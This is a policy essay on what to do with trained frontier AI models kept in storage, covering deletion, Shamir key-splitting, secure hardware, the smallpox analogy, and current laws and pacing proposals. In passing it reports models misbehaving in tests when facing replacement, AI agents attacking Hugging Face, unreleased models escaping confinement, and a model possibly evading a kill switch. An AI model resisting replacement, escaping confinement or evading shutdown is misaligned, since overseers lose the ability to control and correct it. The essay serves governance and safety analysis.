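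Training a frontier model also takes tacit knowledge, such as why large runs fail. A total ban lasting decades might therefore make such models much harder to build. But most proposals would allow smaller models, and training them would keep engineers in practice. Code also records more of an AI developer's method than drawings record of a bomb maker's, and anyone can copy it exactly. A stored model that can write training code itself preserves some of the know-how. Developers therefore seem unlikely to lose the ability to build frontier models during an agreement lasting ten or twenty years.

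Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's openly published weights, the developer cannot recall them, and deleting the original does not change what others can do. Deleting a closed model has no effect on this either once a downloadable model has caught up with it. Deletion would therefore remove a capability from the world only if the model was well ahead of everything anyone had published.

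### Reasons to keep the weights

Inspectors may need the files that an agreement requires a developer to destroy, because they cannot re-run samples of past training without the old checkpoints. In Cankaya's design, inspectors receive only hashes, and the developer keeps the files in case inspectors later ask to examine a sample. If the developer deletes the files, inspectors can no longer use the hashes to confirm anything about how it trained the model or what the model could do.

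South Africa's experience supports checking before destroying. It had kept parts from its finished bombs, and inspectors matched their identification numbers to the logbooks. It had no record of how it had dismantled its demonstration device or destroyed its parts, so the inspectors had to rely on what they were told about that device. They recommended destroying the sensitive parts but keeping the archive for another three months in case of questions. An AI agreement could set a similar interval between declaring a model and deleting it. The interval should preferably be longer, since a dispute about a training run could easily last more than three months.

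A reference copy would also help inspectors recognise a forbidden model in use. If every official copy were gone and a hidden one came back into service, inspectors would have nothing to compare its answers with.

Safety researchers may also need old models to investigate an incident after the developer has replaced the model involved, or to find out when a dangerous tendency first appeared. They can test new methods on a model whose faults are already known. Much of this work involves examining or altering the weights, so a model's published answers are a poor substitute.

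In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It mentioned the value of old models to users and researchers, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. It also hoped the promise would reduce a safety problem, since some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. A law or treaty could override a company's promise, but its drafters would have to address these arguments.

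Most of the arguments against destroying stored weights support keeping one copy, but not leaving it with the developer. A copy in locked storage under joint control could serve inspectors and researchers just as well as one the developer holds. There is less reason to keep the developer's other copies, and deleting them would be useful even without proof that none survived. Thieves would have fewer places to steal the model from. A party that secretly kept a copy could not claim it was permitted, and an employee who found one would know it was a violation. The case for destroying the last copy too is strongest for a model that could help someone kill large numbers of people, provided that few copies ever existed and nothing similar is available to download.

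## Could stored models be kept under shared control instead?

Governments could encrypt a declared model and split the key, using a method that dates from 1979, so that no party could decrypt the model alone. For now, though, running the model would give whoever controlled the building a chance to copy it. Hardware secure enough to prevent that is probably several years away.

### Splitting the key

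Under shared control, the developer would encrypt the model's weights and delete the unencrypted copies. Only someone with the key could then read them. A typical key is a random number 32 bytes long, while the weights in the earlier worked example fill a terabyte, so the key is much easier to divide and guard than the weights.

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Shamir showed how to divide a key so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. He started from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. This would take 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

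Shamir used a curve instead. Three points determine a parabola, but countless parabolas pass through any two points. To let any three of five holders open a model, a computer picks a random parabola whose height at x = 0 is the key, then gives each holder its height at one other point. In a small example, the key is 13 and the computer picks 5 and 8 at random:

**height = 13 + 5x + 8x²**

The computer divides each height by 31 and keeps only the remainder, so that the size of a number gives nothing away.

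| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 26 | 55 | 100 | 161 | 238 |
| Piece (remainder) | 26 | 24 | 7 | 6 | 21 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating 3 × 26 − 3 × 24 + 7 = 13. Holders 3, 4 and 5 use different multipliers and get 10 × 7 − 15 × 6 + 6 × 21 = 106, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 31. Any three holders can recover the key with a similar formula.

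Together, holders 1 and 2 can work out only that the key is 6 plus the third holder's piece. That piece is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 30, so the key is too, and the two holders know no more about it than an outsider does. A 32-byte key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to guess.

The number of pieces needed to open a model also determines how many holders can block it.

| Pieces needed, out of five | Holders needed to block an opening | Pieces the parties can safely lose |
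|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Two rivals would probably reject a plain three-of-five rule, because three holders friendly to one rival could open a model over the other's objections. Shamir noted that some holders can have more pieces than others. If the United States and China held three pieces each, three neutral states held one each, and opening a model required seven pieces, both rivals and at least one neutral state would have to agree.

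The computer that creates the key briefly holds all of it, as does the computer that later rebuilds it, so both sides would need to inspect those machines. They would also have to check the model before it was encrypted, since encrypted files look like random data and a party could hand over a terabyte of noise. Inspectors could test the model on a computer that both sides trusted, record a hash of its weights and then watch the encryption.

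### Running a locked model

Chips normally have to decrypt a model's weights before using them, so a split key protects the model only while nobody is running it. Several proposals would extend this protection to a running model.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes *model locking*, in which chips would encrypt a model's weights as they produced them during training, and only approved chips could run the model. A regulator or treaty organisation would issue the keys, perhaps with several parties authorising each release. Model locking would not stop a developer from misusing the model internally, and it could not apply to models already trained on ordinary chips.

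*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that enforces agreed rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe the secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), explains that an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for checking what chips have done, but not for controlling what they will do. Stored weights need an enclosure that wipes the keys when opened, because by the time an inspector noticed a broken seal, the intruder would have a copy.

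A more ambitious design is the "secure weight module", a device that would store and run a model entirely inside a tamper-resistant case. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that today's confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no general-purpose software to attack. It would accept requests and return answers, with no command for reading out the weights. Leading firms estimate that making such hardware resistant to attack by a state would take 18 months to four years. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to take several years.

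They also warn that someone must decide who holds the module's keys. In current systems, the hardware vendor usually holds them. An agreement to divide a model's key among five governments would achieve little if one American chip company could bypass it.

Companies could protect the whole building sooner. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of rules for sites that could resist the most capable states. The weights would stay in an enclave at a single site with no connection to outside networks. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow any attempt to smuggle the weights out, even if all other protections failed. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and important operations would need two people's approval, possibly through a split key. The aim is to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

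That standard is meant to protect a company from spies and disloyal staff, but a joint vault would also have to be safe from the host country's government. Two employees of the same company would not reassure a rival, so each side would need its own people present. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that chip makers' security promises exclude physical attacks, the kind a host government would be best placed to attempt.

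Another approach is to build the model into the chip. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the company Taalas makes chips that permanently store one model's weights in the silicon, and each chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for a user. Inspectors could count such chips much as they count warheads. But the factory needs the weights to make the chips, so everyone would have to trust it to delete them afterwards.

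### Seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors already monitor stored material they do not own. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras. Cameras and radiation detectors cover long operations such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks. The IAEA receives some of the data in real time and reviews the rest on site.

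These records are useful only if they have no gaps. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009 and restarted work on enriched uranium and plutonium within a few years. Outsiders have since had to rely on satellite images, traces of radioactive gas and seismic data, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*. Iran's unaccounted-for uranium is a more recent example.

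Seals and cameras would work well on a vault of disks, which rarely need to move. Encryption would also make a gap in monitoring less serious than it is for uranium. North Korea kept material it could use when it expelled the inspectors, but a government that seized a vault of encrypted models would still need enough pieces of each key to decrypt them. Inspectors should therefore worry most about the computers that decrypt the weights, where a gap of a few minutes could be long enough to make a readable copy.

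### The smallpox virus

Smallpox virus can multiply from a single sample, and two laboratories have held the official stocks since the 1980s. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2022) reports that 75 laboratories had the virus in 1975. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, the others destroyed their samples or gave them up. By 1984 the only official stocks were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. Russia moved its stock to Vector, a research centre in Siberia, in 1994.

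Most experts expected the smallpox virus to be destroyed soon. Before a WHO committee met in 1986, one of its members consulted about 60 virologists in 21 countries, and only five wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. The committee then made a series of decisions, as did the World Health Assembly later, where WHO's member states vote.

| Year | Decision | Date for destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Committee calls for destruction | December 1993 |
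| 1996 | Assembly endorses destruction | June 30, 1999 |
| 1999 | Assembly allows temporary retention | 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Assembly extends temporary retention | None until members agree on one |
| 2011 | Assembly reaffirms destruction but delays it | None; three-year delay |
| 2024 | Assembly endorses continued retention | None; review by 2029 |

In 2011 the United States wanted to delay destroying the remaining smallpox virus stocks by five years, while a group of countries led by Iran wanted them destroyed, according to KFF, a health policy organisation. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed the destruction it recommended in 1996, but it has never revoked the recommendation (Moss and Smith, 2021, *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication*).

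Supporters of destruction worry that the virus could escape. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* adds that if the official stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate, and that keeping them gives hostile states an excuse for their own weapons programmes.

Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus want it for research. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that in 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought scientists still needed the virus to develop antiviral drugs, but not safer vaccines, beyond the vaccine studies already approved. Members were divided over whether it was needed for diagnostic tests. The research has also helped against mpox, a related disease.

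Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, who work at Vector, call destroying the smallpox stocks pointless because others could still obtain the virus. Researchers have already built the related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. In 2014 staff at an American government laboratory found vials that had been forgotten for decades, six of which contained live smallpox virus. *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak* reports that a US intelligence review concluded that four countries held undeclared stocks, though only the two official stocks are confirmed.

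Scientists may work with the virus only at the two laboratories and need WHO's permission, which covers a defined purpose and period. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's DNA. WHO inspects the two laboratories about every two years.

These rules stayed in effect after the United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on January 22, 2026, which CDC announced in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Senator Kaine's office published a letter warning that the withdrawal increased the danger from the virus, because WHO oversees both laboratories. But WHO's inspectors still visited Atlanta that spring, and WHO (2026) reported no problems that needed immediate correction.

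WHO doesn't physically control either freezer, so both countries could use the smallpox virus without its permission. They have little reason to, since smallpox would be a poor weapon for a state whose own people could catch it. The owner of a frontier model would be far more tempted to use it, so an AI agreement would need a split key as a physical barrier to unauthorized use.

### Theft, refusal and collusion

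Sealing a model would not affect undeclared copies made earlier. But it would reduce the risk of theft while the model stayed locked, because the developer's servers would no longer hold the weights in readable form. As of December 2025, there were no confirmed public cases of model weights being stolen, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

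A joint vault holding the best models of several countries would be an unusually attractive target. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Spies with those resources would probably try to steal pieces of the key, or wait until someone opened a model for legitimate work. The holders could make stolen pieces less useful by regularly replacing the whole set, without changing the key itself. Old pieces don't work with new ones, but three old pieces still work together, so the holders would have to destroy each old set.

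Three holders could also collude. If they had the encrypted files, they could rebuild the key in private and copy the model, and the calculation would leave no trace for the other two to find. The parties should therefore guard the encrypted files as well as the key. This conflicts with the need for backups, because colluding holders could use any extra copy of the files.

Refusal may be a more common problem. A developer might want its model back once permitted models had caught up with it, and rival governments could refuse in order to protect their own companies, or demand unrelated concessions. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. A lower threshold avoids this but makes collusion easier. It would also let a small group of governments reserve the strongest models for themselves. Baker and colleagues want to require several parties' approval to prevent this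 kind of concentration of power.

### Rules for access and release

For research access, an agreement could copy much of the smallpox system. A committee would approve each project for a set purpose and period, and researchers would send their code to the vault and receive only the results. The agreement should also limit the number of chips in the vault. At the speeds in the earlier worked example, 16 chips would produce 8,000 tokens a second, enough for 160 tasks at once. They would need four years to produce a trillion tokens, so training a copy of the model on its answers would be slow. A data link just fast enough to carry 8,000 tokens of text a second would take about a year to transfer the 1-terabyte weights out of the vault.

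*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers looser access for a model that countries had trained together. The project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country. The paper compares this idea to President Eisenhower's proposal for an international bank of nuclear material. But a licensee could copy the weights before returning them, so sending out the weights of a model dangerous enough to lock away would in practice end joint control.

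Emergency rules would have to distinguish between running a model in the vault, which the parties can stop, and releasing its weights, which they cannot undo. The parties might let three of five key holders approve a few days of use, for example to find software flaws during a major cyberattack, but require all five to approve releasing the weights. A split key alone cannot enforce this distinction, because anyone who reassembles it can decrypt everything. The parties would need secure hardware to enforce the different limits, or would have to supervise the work themselves. They would also need to keep key holders on call, because the model would be of little help in an emergency if consent took two weeks, however quickly it loaded.

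The smallpox record suggests that an expiry date has little effect unless the agreement specifies what happens when the parties disagree. Keeping the virus became the default, and "temporary" retention has lasted for decades. An AI agreement could require destruction on a fixed date unless a large majority voted to keep the model. If the decryption key were split among five holders, with any three pieces needed to use it, the parties would not have to find every encrypted copy of the model. Once three holders had destroyed their pieces, the other two could not decrypt any copy. Nobody could prove that a holder had kept no duplicate of its piece, but only three of the five would need to have destroyed theirs completely.

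Withdrawal raises a similar problem, because a departing party might keep its piece. The remaining four could issue new pieces among themselves, and the departed party's piece would become useless once at least three of the four had destroyed their old pieces.

The agreement would also have to specify whether a party that leaves gets its own model back. A party that got its model back immediately could have one of the world's strongest models running the same day, but few governments would agree to hand over a model they could never get back. A compromise would be to return the model only at the end of a notice period, such as the four months that Finke recommends, and to let the other parties reclaim theirs on the same day.

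## What do current laws and proposals say about models already trained?

Current laws let a developer keep a trained model it isn't using, and require little more than protecting the files. Their other requirements begin when the developer trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. Proposals made in autumn 2026 would let governments intervene earlier, but most would still leave finished models in storage.

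### The laws already passed

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the number in the earlier worked example. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so notice may be due before training ends. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

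These duties fall on developers that put models on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model, provided that the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that trained a model in Virginia and stored it there without releasing it would have a good argument that these duties did not apply. Even when a model is on the market, the Commission's strongest power is to have it withdrawn or recalled, which does not affect the developer's own copy.

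The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, deals with storage more directly. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, and to keep a register of the devices and places where they store unreleased weights. The register is close to the declaration that inspectors would want under a treaty, but it is internal to the company.

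The duty to protect the weights ends once anyone can download a more capable model. Downloadable models have been close behind closed ones, so that could happen within a year or so of a model being shelved, though a freeze would delay it.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and how they secure unreleased weights. They must also report on each new model when they make it available to others. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. The theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury.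 The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which equals 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

| | Training | Internal use | Release | Storage |
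|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission, for models meant for the European market | Largely exempt | Full duties | Little, unless the model is also on the market |
| EU code of practice | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | Report on the model | Protection until publication or deletion; internal register of copies |
| California and New York | No separate approval | Risk assessments | Report on the model | Security for unreleased weights |

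California's rules cover internal use, so they improve on rules that begin at release. But a developer that trains a model and leaves it idle has no internal use to assess and no release to report, so it could keep the weights securely for years without telling anyone in government about the model.

### Bills and thresholds

Lawmakers in the United States and standards bodies in China are also using training computation to decide which models to regulate. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, and a framework from the Chinese standards committee TC260 both have a special category for the most powerful systems. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests that an international agreement could start with a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations, combined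 with capabilities well beyond the previous best. It identifies testing before deployment as the strongest point of agreement between the two countries. Such testing could help prevent careless releases, but developers would not have to test models they never deployed.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving the US government legal authority to block or deter the deployment of a model that poses catastrophic risks. Repeated violations would bring rising fines tied to the company's worldwide revenue. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would also have to maintain a robust security programme, the requirement most relevant to stored models.

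Thresholds based on training computation can miss a smaller model distilled from a larger one. The model in the worked example took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If its developer distilled it at the ratio reported for the small model DistilBERT, the new model would take only 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one, unless regulators also counted the computation behind the answers it was trained on.

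Two tougher American bills came up in CBS's September interview with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to 龙, in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, one concerned an "AI kill switch" and the other, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Amodei said a kill switch could not be the only safeguard because a powerful enough model might evade it, and he rejected a complete ban because it would give up AI's medical benefits. A kill switch would add little protection against stored models, because they are already off and the danger is that someone will turn them on.

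### A treaty that lets existing models run

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, is much more restrictive about new models. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress toward AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, and the halt could last decades.

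| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, and inspectors would check that approved runs used only methods on a permitted list. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

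Existing models could stay in use under the treaty, which aims to stop capabilities from advancing while preserving the benefits people already get from AI. Inspectors would first check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Allowing existing models makes the treaty easier to accept, since few governments would agree to switch off products that their citizens and businesses use every day. It would also make a stored model very valuable. The model in the worked example took 500 times as much computation as the treaty would allow for a new one. If training methods became ten times as efficient each year, a legal run could match it after about 2.7 years. If efficiency only doubled each year, that would take nine years, and the restrictions on research are meant to make progress even slower.

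The chip limit restricts training far more than use. At the H100's official speed and the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 16 chips would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and more than 1,200 years to train the model in the worked example. But 16 chips are enough to run that model once someone has trained it, so a party with a hidden copy could use it on a cluster small enough to be legal outside a monitored site.

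A lower chip limit would help only a little, because owners can compress models or run them slowly on fewer chips. The parties would do better to define "existing" narrowly. They could list the permitted models on the day the treaty took effect, with a cryptographic hash of each, and treat any other frontier model as new, regardless of when its owner claimed to have trained it. Otherwise, a developer could secretly train a forbidden model and pass it off as an old one. To draw up the list, the parties would also have to decide openly whether to permit unreleased models.

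MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but would be less effective if AI improves or people find new ways to develop it.

### Amodei's September plan

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded by advising the government to use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that during a test, AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) describes the attack as one of several incidents in which unreleased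 models escaped from confinement inside AI companies. A law that applied to models only after their release would not have covered any of these incidents.

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

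Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Democratic countries and their companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He compared talks with China to the strategic arms limitation talks of the Cold War. The comparison fits the storage problem, perhaps better than he intended, because the first agreement from those talks froze the number of missile launchers but did not count warheads.

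His proposals would reach different distances into a developer's storage.

| Arrangement | What it would restrain | What could remain in storage |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Unsafe practices that the company would rather not reveal | Any model, though evaluators might learn that it exists |
| Standards shared by democratic countries' companies | Unsafe releases and the rate of progress | Finished models awaiting release, and older ones |
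| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | One use | Every model, including those able to help with such weapons |
| A "speed limit" shared with China | Each side's rate of progress | Models trained before the limit, unless the parties declared them |

Amodei discussed the last two in his CBS interview. He thought the United States and China could probably agree on the biological weapons ban, but was unsure whether a shared speed limit was possible because the military advantage of getting ahead is so large.

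The embedded evaluators would probably do the most to address model storage, though this is not their main purpose. They would examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, so they could compare its training records with the models it acknowledged. But they would need permission to ask about models nobody was running, and they would work inside companies, while the government that most wanted a hedge might keep its copy on a military network.

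Amodei said any slowdown by the democracies should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian governments (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that an American pause would give China's closest company about six months to catch up. If that estimate is roughly right, the United States could not gain the year or two he wanted without an agreement.

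An American company could delay its releases by six months and keep its newest models in storage. Its products would lose their lead over Chinese ones, but the stored models would still be ahead. China could see the delay but not the stored models, and would have little reason to treat the delay as restraint.

Other company leaders quickly supported him. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was considering slowing development (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI had already delayed the launch of its Astra model that month to strengthen its safeguards. The delay was evidently brief, because Astra led Epoch AI's rankings by the end of September.

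### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces passages under which companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as public release. This would close most of the gap left by laws that apply only from release. A block on training could prevent a dangerous model from being created, while a block on deployment would leave the developer with a finished one, as the Commerce Department's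 order did in June.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. If a developer finished such a model every 60 days and each had to wait 90 days, it would have one or two waiting at any time. The company could still sell these models or use them for other work, so they would not necessarily be dormant. But if it decided to break the rule, it could immediately use them to improve future frontier models.

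If a waiting period starts when training ends, a model that has been in storage for a year has already completed it, and its owner could retrieve it and use it for AI research the same day. Starting the period at first internal use, or at the end of safety testing, would avoid this.

Acting unilaterally, Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day waiting period and delayed a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated how much each measure would slow the arrival of more powerful systems.

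| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days while the company's other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, but the low estimate for the training delay is plausible. Postponing one run doesn't affect the models a company already has, which it can keep using for research.

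Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. This would handle stored models better than a rule about new models, because the cap applies to whatever model the researchers are using, regardless of when it was trained or how long it was stored. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from ordinary use, and companies could easily dispute how their work was classified.

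Amodei also argued against letting a federal law override stricter state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agreed with both points. Such an override could remove California's duty to secure unreleased weights if the federal law applied only from release onward.

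### The White House accord and the hotline

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reported that it creates no legally binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning it into regulation. Amodei wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

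Auditors could in principle ask a company to list every frontier model it had trained and check that the weights were secure. A board could require its approval before anyone returned a shelved model to service. Neither would be difficult for a company that already kept the register described in the European code. But a voluntary audit gives a rival government little assurance, particularly if the company can choose what the auditor sees or end the arrangement.

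Two weeks earlier, Trump had opposed a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins overall. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms offered to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is therefore better understood as an agreement about how companies supervise themselves than as a limit on how far they advance.

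The White House also announced an incident-reporting hotline with China in September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Amodei welcomed it. One government could use the hotline to reassure the other after an accident, or to warn it that a model's weights had been stolen. But a model stored safely causes no incident to report. The hotline would be more useful for stored models if the two governments also used it to announce that they were returning one to service, much as nuclear powers notify one another of missile tests.

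### Objections to pacing

Critics in China and elsewhere objected to the condition that America keep its lead. 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from a Shanghai news site known in English as Guancha, said American technologists feared both losing control of AI and being overtaken by China. It noted that Amodei wanted to tighten restrictions on chips, distillation and model weights while proposing a slowdown. It also quoted David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that companies worried about their own models were free to slow down on their own, and that trading some performance for reliability was good business anyway. On this view, pacing looks like a way for the leading companies to protect their position.

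The suspicion is understandable even if Amodei is sincere. Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times, a policy adviser also objected to Amodei's tone, because he had called China a "grave danger" while hoping for its cooperation. A freeze that ignored stored models would considerably strengthen the Chinese objection, because the side with the best unreleased models would keep an advantage that the other could not measure or legally match.

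The complaint about self-policing is also strong. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. In a newsletter on the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who found an undeclared model in a company's storage could report it, but unless a law made the omission an offence, the company might suffer only embarrassment. Amodei's call in November for mandatory testing and evaluators with legal backing partly meets this objection, but the accord does not.

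Others doubt that governments could verify each other's promises. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust. Amodei agrees that any deal with China needs strict verification. After some years of preparation, governments could verify large training runs at known sites, but they cannot do the same today for hidden copies of trained models. A warning sign based on new training could therefore miss a party restarting an old model.

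In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". His scepticism is hard to dismiss for stored models, because a promise not to use a model for one purpose leaves the model intact, and a single copy could be enough to break the promise. A ban on using AI for biological weapons might still be worth having, because it would give both governments a shared reason to secure dangerous models against terrorists, which they already want to do, without requiring either to prove what its laboratories held.

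### What the drafts leave open

Drafters have focused on rules that apply when a developer starts a training run, gives its staff access to a model or launches a product. Taking a model out of storage should also trigger rules. An agreement could require the owner to give notice beforehand and to test the model again with current tools. This would place little burden on honest developers, and a party that restarted a model without notice would be in breach immediately, without anyone having to prove what it was using the model for.

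Governments' own models are a larger omission. The EU's AI Act excludes national security systems, and the American proposals are mostly written for companies. Yet governments are the most likely to keep models deliberately as a hedge. Two rival governments could each regulate their companies strictly and still keep copies of the best models on military networks. A treaty would have to bind governments as well as companies, and specify whether a company that gives its weights to the state has disposed of them.

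Drafters also need to settle what happens to a model after a regulator blocks it. The developer might delete it, lock it away under joint control, or keep it until better safeguards are ready. Each option could suit some models, but if the developer chooses, it usually keeps the weights. If an agreement required destruction, Anthropic would have to break its promise to preserve its models' weights. If the agreement didn't specify what to do with blocked models, the most dangerous ones could be among the best preserved.

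## Does keeping a hedge weaken an agreement or hold it together?

A hedge can weaken an agreement or hold it together, depending mainly on whether the other parties know about it and who can access it. A stored model that one government controls alone weakens an agreement, because its rivals must plan for its use at any time. A declared model locked under joint control could strengthen an agreement by letting honest parties recover quickly if someone cheated. But if AI speeds up research enough, they might be unable to catch up with a cheater who has even a short head start.

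### Deterrence without weapons

The idea of enforcing an agreement with spare capacity appeared as early as 1946, in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan for the international control of atomic energy. The report acknowledged that an international authority could not defend its nuclear plants against the countries they stood in. Its answer, which Ford (2024) quotes in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, was that other countries would have similar plants, so a country that seized the plants on its territory would not necessarily gain an advantage.

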